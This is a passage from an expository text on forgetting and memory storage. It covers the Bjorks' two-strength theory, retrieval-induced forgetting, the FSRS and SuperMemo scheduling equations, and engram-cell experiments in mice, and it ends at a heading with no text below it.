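In the inhibition account, which the Bjorks favour, people suppress "banana" because it comes to mind while they are looking for "orange". The blocking account attributes the forgetting to the test, when the strengthened "orange" gets in the way. Storm and Levy (2012), in *A progress report on the inhibitory account of retrieval-induced forgetting*, review three findings that favour inhibition:

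- Studying "orange" again instead of retrieving it strengthens it about as much, but usually does not cause forgetting of "banana".
- Trying to retrieve a word from letters that fit no answer causes as much forgetting as successful practice, although it strengthens no competitor.
- The forgetting can also appear with a new cue. If people have studied "tomato" as something red and then practised another red thing, they can have trouble recalling "tomato" even from a cue unrelated to redness.

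Each finding has exceptions or another possible explanation. Raaijmakers and Jakab argue that extra study may strengthen the link between "fruit" and "orange" less than retrieval does, in which case blocking would also predict less forgetting. Other experimenters have disputed the results obtained with new cues. In *Does inhibition cause forgetting after selective retrieval*, Potter, Huszar and Huber (2018) report a reanalysis and a failure to replicate.

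In 2013, Jonker, Seli and Colin MacLeod proposed a third account, which needs neither inhibition nor blocking. They argued that retrieval practice changes a person's mental context, so when the cue "fruit" appears at the test, the person searches the recent practice session, where "banana" never occurred. If this is right, restudying some words after a change of context should also make people forget the others. In *Explaining retrieval-induced forgetting*, Buchli, Storm and Bjork (2016) concluded that such a change was not enough to cause forgetting.

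How long the forgetting lasts could help show whether "banana" has become weaker in memory or only harder to reach. Meixensperger and Bäuml tested 192 people in one experiment and 128 in another. The table shows the size of the forgetting effect as d.

| Delay after practice | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 4 hours | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 24 hours | 0.18 | 0.22 |
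| 7 days | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The effect was no longer statistically significant after a day, and after a week it was almost gone. One possible reason is that people forget so many words of both kinds that little difference can remain. To check this, Meixensperger and Bäuml compared the proportion of words lost over time. For example, if recall of the control words fell from 60 to 40 per cent, a loss of one-third, the same rate of loss would take the impaired words from 45 to 30 per cent, still 10 points behind. In both experiments people forgot the impaired words at a lower rate, so recall of them caught up.

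Other results fit the theory less neatly. Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012), in *On the durability of retrieval-induced forgetting*, found that the effect could last a week. They used five rounds of practice instead of the usual three, which may have made the forgetting stronger.

When impaired words catch up without further study, they have probably lost access rather than storage. But a theory doesn't need two strengths to explain this recovery. Context change predicts that the impairment will fade, and so does blocking if competition between the words weakens with time. The Bjorks' theory also needs an added assumption, that the impaired words somehow recover from inhibition. Otherwise, two sets of words with equal storage strength might be expected to lose retrieval strength at the same proportional rate, and the impaired words would stay behind.

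### Relearning after retrieval-induced forgetting

More surprisingly, the theory predicts that the impaired words should gain more from restudy than the control words, and may even overtake them, because the impaired words have less retrieval strength but the same storage strength. Storm and colleagues tested this prediction in a 2008 experiment.

In one experiment, 240 students saw 48 category–word pairs, one per second, with six words in each of eight categories. For four of the categories, the students then tried to think of members that had not been on the list, given the first two letters of each. Every studied word in those four categories was therefore a competitor and might become harder to recall. The students found an answer only about a third of the time.

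In a round of restudy, students saw 24 of the original pairs again for one second each. Half of these came from categories they had practised and half from the other categories. Five groups of 48 students went through different sequences:

1. Practice only.
2. Practice, then restudy.
3. Practice, restudy, practice.
4. Practice, restudy, practice, restudy.
5. Practice, restudy, practice, restudy, practice.

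Five minutes later, the students tried to recall all 48 words from the category names and first letters. For words they never restudied, the forgetting grew with each round of practice. After one round, they recalled 29 per cent of impaired words and 30 per cent of control words. These figures were 26 and 31 per cent after two rounds, and 22 and 31 per cent after three.

Storm and colleagues measured the effect of restudy by comparing the two groups that ended with restudy, groups 2 and 4, with groups 1 and 3, which had the same amount of practice but one fewer round of restudy.

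| Words recalled | Impaired by practice | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Groups 1 and 3, ending with practice | 31% | 36% |
| Groups 2 and 4, ending with restudy | 45% | 42% |

The impaired words gained 14 points after restudy and the control words gained 6, a statistically significant difference. The impaired words' final lead of 3 points was not significant (p = 0.07). If restudy had left the two sets equal, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence that the impaired words caught up with the control words than that they overtook them.

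In group 5, students did a third round of practice after their last restudy and recalled 44 per cent of the restudied impaired words and 43 per cent of the restudied control words. Storm and colleagues believe that the last round of practice impaired the words again, but earlier gains from restudy made up for it.

Storm and colleagues argue that blocking should have persisted after restudy, because the words students had practised were still strong. This is a reasonable objection to the blocking explanation, but restudy may also have reminded students which words were on the list and so helped them set aside the others.

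A theory with one strength and changing cues could also explain the result. Suppose 20 of Estes's elements are available at any moment, and a word is connected to all 20 when the student first studies it. Producing the names of other fruits might change how the student thinks about fruit, so that only 15 connected elements are available for "banana" before restudy, compared with 18 for a control word. Restudy then adds 5 new connections for "banana" and 2 for the control word, for totals of 25 and 22. "Banana" starts restudy at a disadvantage but will be easier to recall later, when the cues have changed again. This explanation assumes that practice changes the cues more for one category than for another, which the experiment did not measure.

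The finding also has a mixed record in later experiments. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large project that repeated published psychology experiments, classed its replication of the relearning study by Storm and colleagues as a failure. This classification was based on the direction and statistical significance of the result, so it doesn't indicate how far the replication fell short.

Storm, Bjork and Bjork returned to the question in their 2012 study of 64 students. Forgetting lasted a week when students did not see the words again, but studying them between rounds of practice eliminated it. The theory also predicts that the impaired words will have an advantage after a longer delay, because their greater storage strength would make them fade more slowly. Eliminating the disadvantage is weaker evidence for the theory than finding that advantage would be.

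Some later studies suggested that the forgetting could survive restudy. Storm and Soares (2022), in *Relearning can eliminate the effect of retrieval-induced forgetting*, acknowledge that this would mean more than a temporary loss of access. In two new experiments, they found that restudy did eliminate the forgetting, even after three rounds of retrieval practice. This strengthens the case that impaired words can be recalled as well as other words after restudy, but the Bjorks' more distinctive prediction is that they should be recalled better.

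### Marginal knowledge

People can also lose access to facts they have known for years. Someone may have learned at school who wrote a novel but be unable to name the author now. Psychologists call such facts marginal knowledge. In 2014 Allison Cantor and colleagues reported that brief exposure to these facts could make them accessible again. The Bjorks would say that the facts have low retrieval strength but considerable storage strength, like the childhood telephone number.

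People can also learn a new fact from a brief exposure, so an experimenter has to show that once-known facts benefit more than unfamiliar ones. A single strength could explain even that result. Suppose a person can recall a fact only if its strength is at least 0.5, and seeing the answer adds 0.2. At first, the person can recall neither a half-forgotten fact with a strength of 0.4 nor an unfamiliar fact with a strength of 0. Seeing the answers raises the half-forgotten fact to 0.6, so the person can now recall it, but raises the unfamiliar fact only to 0.2.

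## Two-variable equations in review-scheduling software, 1995 to 2026

The Bjorks' rules give the direction of each change in strength but not its size. Flashcard software needs the size to choose the day to show each card again. Its developers have therefore written two-variable theories of memory as equations and fitted them to records of real reviews.

### Retrievability and stability

Piotr Wozniak, the Polish author of the flashcard program SuperMemo, arrived at two variables through his work on scheduling reviews. He and Edward Gorzelanczyk had looked for the schedule that would keep a learner's recall of word pairs at about 95 per cent with the fewest reviews. In the schedule they found, the first interval was several days, and each later interval was the previous one multiplied by a constant factor.

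In *Two components of long-term memory* (1995), Wozniak, Gorzelanczyk and Murakowski argued that a single measure of strength could not explain how forgetting changes with repeated review. A learner might have a 97 per cent chance of recalling a word some time after the first review, and the same chance some time after the second. Her chance will fall more slowly after the second review, so something besides her present chance of recall must have changed. Wozniak and his colleagues used retrievability (R) for the present chance of recall and stability (S) for the quantity that determines how slowly it falls.

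The argument shows that R alone does not fully describe a memory, but not what else a full description needs. The paper also claimed that nobody had reported stability before, overlooking the Bjorks' 1992 chapter. Even earlier, Wayne Wickelgren's *Single-trace fragility theory of memory dynamics* (1974) gave each trace a strength, which determines recall, and a fragility, which determines how susceptible the trace is to decay.

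Wozniak, Gorzelanczyk and Murakowski (2005), in *Building memory stability through rehearsal*, measured stability as the number of days that R takes to fall to 90 per cent. If forgetting is exponential, then after t days

R = 0.9^(t/S)

A card with a stability of 10 days has a 90 per cent chance of recall after 10 days and an 81 per cent chance after 20. From SuperMemo's records they also estimated the factor by which a successful review multiplies stability. For a card with a stability of one day, and with R in per cent, their average parameters give

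factor = 76 × e^(−0.031R) − 2

The factor is 2.7 if the learner reviews the card when R is 90 per cent, and 20 if she waits until R is 40 per cent. But it applies only if she remembers the answer. Multiplying the factor by the chance of success gives 2.4 at 90 per cent, 8.0 at 40 per cent and 5.4 at 10 per cent, so a moderately long wait is best, as in the reminding account of spacing.

Wozniak and colleagues had much less data at low values of R. SuperMemo schedules reviews to keep R above 90 per cent, so R usually falls lower only when learners put off their reviews because of a holiday or an illness.

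### The equations of FSRS

FSRS, the Free Spaced Repetition Scheduler, is an open-source algorithm based on Wozniak's model and available in the flashcard program Anki. After trying to recall an answer, the user presses "Again", "Hard", "Good" or "Easy", where "Again" means she forgot it. In the documentation, FSRS's developer, Jarrett Ye, describes each card by its retrievability, stability and difficulty, D, which is between 1 and 10. Expertium, a contributor to the project, calls difficulty "just a crude heuristic".

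In FSRS-5, a version from 2024, the forgetting curve is

R = (1 + (19/81) × t/S)^(−0.5)

When t equals S, the bracket is 100/81 and R is 0.9, as the definition of stability requires. This curve flattens out more than Wozniak's exponential curve. When t is ten times S, it gives a 55 per cent chance of recall, compared with 35 per cent on Wozniak's.

Ye adopted a power curve of this kind in July 2023, according to *the history of fsrs for anki*. Wozniak and colleagues believe that each memory fades exponentially and that power curves result from mixing memories of different stability. When they mixed equal numbers of memories with stabilities of 1 and 40, a power curve explained 97 per cent of the variation in the combined curve, and an exponential curve explained 90 per cent. A curve that fits a whole collection of cards may therefore not describe how any single card is forgotten.

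After a success graded "Good", the new stability is

S × [1 + e^(w₈) × (11 − D) × S^(−w₉) × (e^(w₁₀(1 − R)) − 1)]

After a failure, it is

w₁₁ × D^(−w₁₂) × [(S + 1)^(w₁₃) − 1] × e^(w₁₄(1 − R))

The w's are weights, which FSRS can fit to a user's own reviews. With the default values listed by Borretti, in *Implementing FSRS in 100 Lines*, and a difficulty of 5, the two formulas become

success: S × [1 + 28.1 × S^(−0.119) × (e^(1.02(1 − R)) − 1)]

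failure: 1.62 × [(S + 1)^0.296 − 1] × e^(2.27(1 − R))

In the formula for success, the last bracket is zero when R is 1, so reviewing a card the learner is certain to recall does not increase S. The bracket grows as R falls. The term S^(−0.119) makes the proportional gain smaller as S increases. FSRS-6, which Anki introduced in version 25.07, keeps these two formulas but also fits the exponent of the forgetting curve to the user.

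### One card through a success and a lapse

For a card with a difficulty of 5 and a stability of 10 days, the result of a successful review depends on when the review takes place.

| Review after | Retrievability | New stability if recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99% | 12.5 days |
| 10 days | 90% | 33 days |
| 30 days | 77% | 68 days |

Suppose the learner reviews the card on day 10, recalls the answer, and sees the card again 33 days later. Her chance of recall is again 90 per cent, but this time she fails. Anki shows her the answer, and FSRS reduces the card's stability from 33 days to 3.75. It also raises the card's difficulty, which slows later gains in stability.

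A new card graded "Good" starts with a stability of 3.2 days, so the lapsed card is only slightly more stable than a new one. More of the earlier learning survives if the card was very stable before the lapse. A card that lapses from a stability of 1,000 days under the same conditions still has a stability of about 14 days, more than four times that of a new card. This advantage over a new card resembles Ebbinghaus's savings.

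### Whether stability is storage strength

*Free spaced repetition scheduler*, a description of the algorithm, equates stability with storage strength and retrievability with retrieval strength. Matuschak, in *Two-component model of memory*, more cautiously calls the pairs analogous. High stability slows forgetting, as high storage strength does, and both increase more after a successful review when the item was hard to recall.

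The FSRS formula for a lapse does not fit the theory that storage strength never falls, because it cuts stability by almost nine-tenths in the example above. In 2005, Wozniak and colleagues used a more drastic rule that returned a card to its starting stability after any failure.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the program can only estimate a card's stability, and each answer gives it new evidence. Suppose a program treats a batch of cards as equally stable, but half have a stability of 100 days and half have a stability of 5, for an average of 52.5 days. Assume that memory of the cards fades exponentially and that reviewing them does not change their stability. The table shows the true average stability of the cards the learner recalls and of those she forgets.

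| Review after | Recalled cards | Forgotten cards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 57 days | 10 days |
| 60 days | 78 days | 12 days |

After 10 days she recalls 99 per cent of the stable cards and 81 per cent of the others, so nearly all her failures are on cards that were weak from the start. A program that tracked these results would correctly make a sharp cut to its estimate of a card's stability after a failure, even though no card had become weaker. Estimated stability can therefore fall even if storage strength never does.

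The same sorting weakens the apparent support for the Bjorks' other rule. Cards recalled after the longer gap would look more stable even if the difficult success had taught nothing extra, because the less stable cards are more likely to have been forgotten. Sorting probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since in this example it raises average stability by at most half, while FSRS more than triples stability after an ordinary success. But sorting and learning are hard to separate in review logs. Spacing experiments are better evidence because the experimenter chooses the gaps and counts every item at the end, including those people forgot along the way.

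Stability corresponds to one effect of storage strength, the slowing of forgetting, so even a perfect estimate of stability would not measure storage strength itself. Stability is the time a memory takes to fade under the conditions of someone's life. If a student of Spanish takes up Italian, the similar words may make her forget her Spanish faster, which would lower the stability of her Spanish cards. In the Bjorks' theory, the storage strength of the Spanish words would not change. The Bjorks also use storage strength to explain how much access a person regains from a reminder, whereas FSRS sets R back to 1 after every review, however well the person knew the item.

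### Spacing from decaying traces

A model can also produce the benefit of spacing without a separate storage strength. Pavlik and Anderson (2005), in *Practice and forgetting effects on vocabulary memory*, worked within ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition that succeeded John Anderson's ACT*. In their account, each encounter with an item adds a trace, which decays as a power of time. If t is the age of a trace and d its decay rate, the trace has a strength of t^(−d). The item's activation, m, is the logarithm of the total:

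m = ln(t₁^(−d₁) + t₂^(−d₂) + …)

Activation alone determines the chance of recall:

chance of recall = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − m)/s))

Here τ is a threshold and s the amount of noise. The benefit of spacing comes from the rule for the decay rate of a new trace, which depends on the item's activation at the moment the trace forms:

d = c × e^m + a

The more active an item already is, the faster its new trace decays. Since e^m is the total strength of the existing traces, a person who restudies a word while it is still fresh in memory adds a trace that soon fades.

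In an earlier conference paper, *An ACT-R Model of the Spacing Effect*, Pavlik and Anderson estimated a as 0.167, c as 0.232, τ as −0.669 and s as 0.252. The following table uses these values for a word studied twice, with times in seconds.

| | Studied 10 seconds apart | Studied 1,000 seconds apart |
|---|---|---|
| Total strength just before the second study | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Decay rate of the second trace | 0.32 | 0.24 |
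| Chance of recall 60 seconds later | 82% | 76% |
| Chance of recall 10,000 seconds later | 7% | 14% |

In the model, time between laboratory sessions counts as about 3 per cent of its real length, so 10,000 seconds of model time would correspond to nearly four days away from the laboratory. The word studied with the shorter gap is easier to recall at first and harder later, a reversal that the Bjorks' theory of two strengths also predicts.

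The model produces this result with one activation value per item, which it computes from the ages and decay rates of the item's traces. Because these can differ between items, two words can have equal activation now and fade at different rates. This answers Wozniak's argument about the two memories at 97 per cent. The traces together hold the information that he assigned to stability and the Bjorks assigned to storage strength.

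Unlike the Bjorks, Pavlik and Anderson attribute forgetting to decay. They also treat failure differently from FSRS. In their experiment, people who got a word wrong saw the right answer again. The model adds this as one more trace, and its equations don't subtract any learning for the mistake.

Pavlik and Anderson fitted the model to results from 40 people who practised Japanese words one, two, four or eight times, with 2, 14 or 98 trials between repetitions, and returned after one or seven days. The five-parameter model's predictions for 162 averages were typically off by 4.6 percentage points. It underestimated recall of words practised eight times at intervals of 14 trials, and Pavlik and Anderson could not explain why.

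### Benchmarks and what they measure

Anki's users have produced far larger sets of data than any laboratory. The FSRS project compares algorithms by fitting them to users' older reviews and asking them to predict newer ones, as *srs benchmark* explains. One run of a development version of FSRS-6, reported in the forum thread *FSRS>=5 is a significant regression for a minority of users*, covered 68,679,005 reviews by 2,061 users. With users weighted by their number of reviews, it gave these averages:

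| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Binned error, RMSE (bins) | 0.047 | Within groups of similar reviews, predicted and actual recall typically differed by about 5 percentage points |
| AUC | 0.708 | Given one success and one failure by the same user, the algorithm gave the success the higher chance of recall about 71% of the time (guessing gives 50%) |
| Log loss | 0.333 | Average penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happened (lower is better) |

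FSRS is good at predicting how many cards in a group people will recall, but only moderately good at predicting which ones. Its log loss means little unless it is compared with another program's on the same reviews. If someone recalled exactly 90 per cent of their cards, a program that used no theory of memory and always predicted 90 per cent would score 0.325.

The choice of measures is also disputed. Expertium, in *Benchmark of Spaced Repetition Algorithms*, says the project itself invented the method behind the binned error. SuperMemo, which sells a competing program, argues that log loss and AUC are unsuitable for judging whether predicted probabilities are accurate, and prefers its own measure. The objection has some force against AUC, which depends only on the order of the predictions, but log loss does penalize inaccurate probabilities.

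Better prediction does not always make a better schedule. In 2025, the flashcard company MaiMemo compared variants of FSRS-3 and FSRS-6 on more than 8,900 new users. According to the preliminary report, the FSRS-6 variant predicted past reviews better on all three measures but did worse on key measures of how the service performed in use. In a school language course, however, Lindsey et al. found that review personalized with a statistical model improved scores on a final exam by 10.0 per cent over a uniform spaced schedule.

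Good predictions do not show what happens in memory. According to *haskell-fsrs*, a 2026 software package, FSRS-7 replaces the single stability of each card with a slow trace and a fast trace, each with its own stability, and has 34 parameters, up from 21 in FSRS-6. If the extra trace improves the predictions, it may reflect two processes in memory, or a more flexible curve may simply fit a mixture of different cards better.

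*Optimizing Memory Retention with Cognitive Models* (Lindsey, Mozer and colleagues, 2009) compares Pavlik and Anderson's model with one in the tradition of Estes, in which a person's mental context drifts at several speeds. Both models fit experiments with two study sessions, so a good fit to those experiments is not enough to choose between them. The context model could also predict the best gap between sessions in four experiments by Cepeda and colleagues from how quickly people forgot the material after studying it once.

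Lindsey and colleagues ran over 200,000 three-session simulations each of Pavlik and Anderson's model and the context model, varying the parameters and the delay before the test. In Pavlik and Anderson's model, the best schedule almost always had a longer gap first and a shorter one second. In the context model, it usually had equal gaps or a longer second gap. The few relevant experiments seemed to support the context model, but with parameters fitted to one older experiment, the best schedule in both models had a shorter second gap.

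## Whether stored memories are ever lost

FSRS lowers its estimate of a card's stability after a lapse, while the Bjorks assume that storage strength never falls. Many psychologists once held the stronger belief that the mind stores every experience permanently. Elizabeth and Geoffrey Loftus examined this belief in a 1980 paper, *On the permanence of stored information in the human brain*. According to The Skeptic's Dictionary, which cites the psychologist Daniel Schacter, 84 per cent of the psychologists the Loftuses surveyed held it.

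The belief that memories are stored permanently came partly from the Canadian neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who electrically stimulated the brains of epilepsy patients before surgery. The school science magazine Catalyst (2013) recounts that some patients reported vivid fragments of memory, and that Penfield wrongly inferred from this that the brain stores all experience. The Loftuses argued that neither Penfield's results nor evidence from hypnosis supports permanent storage. A vivid report is evidence of storage only if the event happened, and someone who reports more under hypnosis may also be inventing more. Even an accurate report would show only that one memory had lasted.

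The Bjorks claim only that what people have learned stays in long-term storage. They allow that many experiences never enter it. To refute the claim, a critic would have to show that something was stored and later disappeared.

### Disrupted consolidation

Wixted argues that a new memory trace is fragile until it has consolidated, and that ordinary mental activity disrupts consolidation even when it does not resemble what the person learned. Forming any new memory may use limited resources in the hippocampus that would otherwise help consolidate the previous one. In experiments with word pairs, by contrast, two answers interfere because they share a cue.

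If Wixted is right, activity soon after learning should harm memory more than the same activity later. In one of Müller and Pilzecker's experiments, people studied six pairs of syllables and then a second list, either 17 seconds or six minutes later. When they were tested after an hour and a half, only those who had studied the second list early had impaired memory of the first. But the early list might have done this only by stopping them from rehearsing. In 1925 E. B. Skaggs tried to prevent rehearsal in every condition, and used algebra problems as the interruption. He generally found the same pattern, though not in every subject.

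Bruce Ekstrand reported an experiment in 1972 that tested how the timing of sleep affects recall. Participants learned word pairs and took a test 24 hours later. Those who slept during the first eight hours recalled 81 per cent, and those who slept during the last eight recalled 66 per cent. Jenkins and Dallenbach had compared sleep with waking, but Ekstrand's two groups had equal amounts of both, so neither total time nor total waking activity can explain the difference. However, the groups learned at different times of day, which might have contributed.

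Alcohol and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form new memories, yet people who take them often remember what they learned just beforehand better than people given a placebo. Wixted's explanation is that fewer new memories form to disrupt the earlier ones. If the drugs instead helped consolidation directly, one would expect them to improve later learning too, as glucose does.

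An experiment by Herbert Weingartner and colleagues seemed to contradict Wixted's view that benzodiazepines improve memory for earlier material by reducing interference from later learning. People studied 12 words ten minutes before taking a benzodiazepine or a placebo, and another 12 an hour and a half after taking it. The drug improved memory for the first list without significantly impairing memory for the second. Weingartner's group concluded that reduced interference could not be the reason, since people had still learned the interfering list. Wixted replies that the second list took up only one minute of nearly two hours, in which people on the drug probably formed few other memories. They did have poor memory for sentences they studied soon afterwards. Wixted's reply is plausible, but it relies on incidental memories that nobody measured.

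Experiments on rats suggest a physical mechanism by which stored memories could be lost. Long-term potentiation is a lasting increase in the strength of connections between neurons, which experimenters can produce with bursts of electrical stimulation. Many neuroscientists regard it as a model of how memories first form. When rats explored a new environment an hour after such stimulation, the potentiation completely disappeared, but exploration a day later had no effect. In another experiment, potentiation faded within a week in untreated rats but persisted in rats given a drug that blocks new potentiation. Rats given the drug after learning a maze also remembered it better.

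These results show that experience can undo a physical change of the kind that learning produces. They are weaker evidence against the Bjorks' view that storage strength is never lost, because the Bjorks could say that a memory disrupted within the hour had little storage strength to begin with. Wixted claims only that new memories partly degrade recent ones.

He also cites the shape of forgetting curves as evidence. As time passes, people lose a smaller proportion of what remains, which would follow if surviving memories became more resistant to forgetting with age. Damage to the hippocampal region likewise tends to spare older memories. But Wozniak and colleagues showed that a mixture of strong and weak memories produces the same kind of curve even if no single memory becomes more resistant.

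A 1939 experiment by E. D. Sisson may have produced failures of both storage and retrieval. People learned ten words, then studied a list of synonyms either straight away, midway through the delay or just before the test. They recalled the original words best when the synonyms came midway. Wixted suggests that early synonyms permanently disrupted consolidation and late ones temporarily blocked retrieval, though he allows for other interpretations. Sisson's recall test could not show that the early damage was permanent.

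### The return of decay

In a talk in 2000, Robert Bjork called decay "one of the most discredited theories in psychology". Altmann and Schunn (2002), in *Integrating Decay and Interference*, quote the remark and then defend the theory. They argue that if a driver passing a series of speed-limit signs remembered every old limit as strongly as the newest, she would soon be unable to tell which one applied. The Bjorks use similar reasoning about telephone numbers, but conclude that old numbers become inaccessible. The speed-limit example supports some kind of fading, but it doesn't show that anything leaves storage.

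Altmann and Schunn also found signs of decay in an experiment that psychologists had long cited against it. In 1965 Nancy Waugh and Donald Norman presented lists of digits at a rate of one or four per second. They then repeated one digit and asked which digit had followed it in the list. Recall depended mainly on how many digits had come after the answer, so Waugh and Norman rejected decay. But people recalled early digits better at the fast rate and late digits better at the slow rate, a difference that Waugh and Norman had dismissed as small.

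Altmann and Schunn explain this pattern by assuming that a digit's strength falls with the square root of its age, and that its chance of recall depends on its strength relative to the others. If the test comes one second after the last digit, the digit five places earlier is 2.25 seconds old at the fast rate, so the last digit is 1.5 times as strong. At the slow rate, the earlier digit is 6 seconds old, and the last is about 2.4 times as strong. Slow presentation therefore gives late digits a larger advantage over early ones. With three fitted parameters, the model accounted for 96.5 per cent of the variation in 18 averages, although the data came from only four people.

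The experiment tested memory over seconds, whereas the Bjorks write about long-term storage. Altmann and Schunn also define decay broadly, as any forgetting that depends on time and not on interference. Their definition includes forgetting caused by Estes's fluctuating stimuli, which happens without any loss of what people have learned. Evidence for decay in this sense is therefore compatible with permanent storage.

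Biological evidence bears more directly on storage. McGeoch complained in 1932 that nobody had shown connections between neurons weakening during forgetting. Wixted points to a 1989 study of the sea slug *Aplysia*, in which training that made the animal more sensitive increased the number of contact points on certain neurons from about 1,200 to almost 3,000. Three weeks later, about five-sixths of that increase had gone, leaving about 1,500 contact points, and the extra sensitivity had declined in parallel. The cause might have been decay or other learning that the experimenters did not detect.

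### Active removal

In 2013, Oliver Hardt, Karim Nader and Lynn Nadel proposed that the brain actively removes memory traces. On their view, decay is a regulated biological process that experimenters might be able to speed up or block.

Much of the relevant work concerns Rac1, a protein that helps control the structure of synapses, the junctions between neurons. *Neural, Cellular and Molecular Mechanisms of Active Forgetting* describes an experiment in which mice normally remembered an object for one to three days. Increasing Rac1 activity in the hippocampus shortened this to less than a day, and inhibiting it extended the memory to up to five days. Neither change affected how long the mice remembered a fear. In another experiment, however, inhibiting Rac1 helped rats retain a fear learned in a single concentrated session, so that they remembered it as well as rats with spaced training. Rac1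 therefore affects some kinds of forgetting, but apparently not all.

A process can speed up forgetting without removing the memory. In *Interplay between α2-chimaerin and Rac1 activity determines dynamic maintenance of long-term memory*, researchers used light to activate Rac1 in the mouse neurons that had been active during training. Activation on the fourth day caused an immediate loss of memory, but by the seventh day memory had returned to a normal or intermediate level. At least in this case, Rac1 activation had mainly made the memory temporarily inaccessible.

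### Recall by light in amnesic mice

Neurons that are active during learning, and whose later reactivation brings back the learned behaviour, are called engram cells. Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram Cells Retain Memory Under Retrograde Amnesia*, used them to ask whether amnesic mice still had a memory that they could not express. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* describes the main steps:

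1. Mice received foot shocks in a chamber. Neurons active during this training produced a light-sensitive protein, which allowed the experimenters to switch them on later.
2. Immediately after training, the mice received anisomycin, a drug that blocks the production of new proteins. The dose prevented the usual strengthening of synapses but still allowed the active cells to acquire the light-sensitive protein.
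3. When the mice later returned to the chamber, they showed amnesia for the shocks. Mice that remember them freeze.
4. When the experimenters shone light on the labelled cells, the mice froze.

The chamber was a natural cue, but it did not bring back the memory. Without the fourth step, the experimenters could have concluded that the drug had prevented the memory from forming.

Ryan and colleagues also found that engram cells in mice with normal memory had stronger synapses and more dendritic spines, the small outgrowths on which many synapses form. Healthcare in Europe's *Retrograde amnesia* (2015) reports that amnesic mice lacked this strengthening but still had enhanced connections between engram cells in the hippocampus and the amygdala, a region important for fear. Ryan's account for general readers, *Where is the engram*, suggests that changes in synaptic strength make memories more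 or less accessible without erasing them.

This resembles the Bjorks' theory, with the pattern of connections corresponding to storage and their strength to access. It also challenges the usual view of consolidation, because something of the memory survived a treatment that should have prevented consolidation. But the mice lost access to the memory almost immediately after learning, so the experiment cannot show what happens to an established memory over months or years.

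A stronger treatment abolished recall triggered by light as well. Kim, Hong and Kaang (2026), in *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall*, gave mice five shocks and then injected them with salt water, anisomycin, or both anisomycin and cycloheximide, another drug that blocks protein synthesis. They tested natural recall in the training chamber and light-triggered recall in a new chamber, where they used light to stimulate the endings of hippocampal engram cells that reach the amygdala.

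| Injection after training | Mice | Recall in the training chamber | Freezing when the light was on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt water | 9 | Normal | Increased |
| Anisomycin | 8 | Impaired | Increased |
| Anisomycin and cycloheximide | 7 | More severely impaired | No significant increase |

The p-values for the first two groups (0.0039 and 0.0078) are the lowest possible for a two-sided version of the test with nine and eight animals, so apparently every mouse in those groups froze more under the light.

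Kim and colleagues suggest that anisomycin alone prevents synapses between engram cells from enlarging, while the drug combination also prevents new ones from forming. Their group had earlier found that blocking protein production for six hours stopped both processes, and that light could then no longer trigger recall. The 2026 experiment did not examine this mechanism directly, so it remains uncertain. The combined drugs might also have weakened the labelling, since a cell has to make protein before light can control it. If Kim and colleagues are right, their strongest treatment prevented the memory from being stored, rather than removing a stored memory.

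### Natural forgetting in mice

Most forgetting happens without drugs. *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* studied this kind of forgetting in mice, which explored objects and were later given a familiar object and a new one. Mice that remember the familiar object spend more time with the new one. The mice did so after a day but not after two weeks, by which time their engram cells were less active and had fewer and smaller spines.

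Switching off the engram cells during the test after one day also made the mice explore both objects equally, so recall depended on those cells. The researchers concluded that activity in the cells was both necessary and sufficient for recall, and that natural forgetting was reversible. A decline in spines therefore does not prove that a memory is gone. Either enough spines remain, or the memory depends on something else.

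Memories can be recovered after much longer periods. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a review of work on one part of the hippocampus, cites an experiment by Axel Guskjolen and colleagues in which light stimulation brought back memories from infancy that adult mice had forgotten. Mice, like people, tend to forget what they learn very early in life, so these memories would be good candidates for complete loss.

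The same review describes changes that may be harder to reverse. Adult mice continue to grow new neurons in this region, and as these join existing circuits, engram cells become less specific to the place where the animal learned. Mice then show fear in other places too. Preventing the growth of new neurons keeps memories precise, and promoting it makes them generalize sooner. A mouse could therefore remember that a certain kind of place is dangerous but lose the details that set one chamber apart. A single value of storage strength for each item does not describe this partial loss.

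Tomás Ryan and Paul Frankland have proposed a general theory of forgetting based on such findings. According to the summary in *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* (Gisquet-Verrier, 2022), forgetting occurs when weaker synapses make engram cells less accessible, and further changes in the cells can reverse it. The review *Engram neurons* similarly interprets the loss of synapses as reduced access to stored information. This interpretation is easier to accept when some of the synapses remain, because if all the connections that learning produced are gone, it is unclear what information is left to access.

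### Whether light restores what was lost

Stimulating engram cells may supply part of the memory that the mouse has lost. To remember the shocks naturally, the mouse needs the sight and smell of the chamber to activate the right cells. The light-sensitive protein marks those cells and lets the experimenter use light to switch them on together. If the connections through which the sight and smell activate the cells had disappeared, the light would still make the mouse freeze, even though part of its memory no longer existed.

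One reply is that light activates only the labelled cells, which can cause freezing only if they are still suitably connected to the brain's fear circuits. The protein does not create those connections. The mice that received both drugs support this reply because they did not freeze under the same stimulation, although weaker labelling might explain this. The recovery after Rac1 activation is also useful evidence, since it happened naturally over three days.

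The reply makes it likely that part of the trace survived, but not that all of it did. Freezing is a crude measure of memory, because a mouse that retains only a link between certain cells and fear may freeze as much as one that remembers the whole chamber.

Researchers also disagree about whether synaptic strength is merely a means of access to a memory. *Encoding of contextual fear memory in hippocampal–amygdala circuit* reports that mice given anisomycin froze less and lacked the usual synaptic strengthening between the hippocampus and the amygdala. Cardozo, de Sousa and colleagues (2025) go further in *Synaptic potentiation of engram cells is necessary and sufficient for context fear*, claiming that context fear requires this strengthening in engram cells and that the strengthening is enough to produce it. If the strength of the synapses is itself the memory, weakening them removes some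 of the memory.

*What is memory?*, a review that supports the connectivity view, describes an experiment in which artificially weakening synapses in the amygdala impaired a learned fear, and strengthening them again restored it. This fits the idea that the memory was still stored but could not be fully retrieved. But the experimenters restored the synapses' strength themselves, so the result would look the same if they had removed part of the memory and then replaced it.

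### What would count as loss

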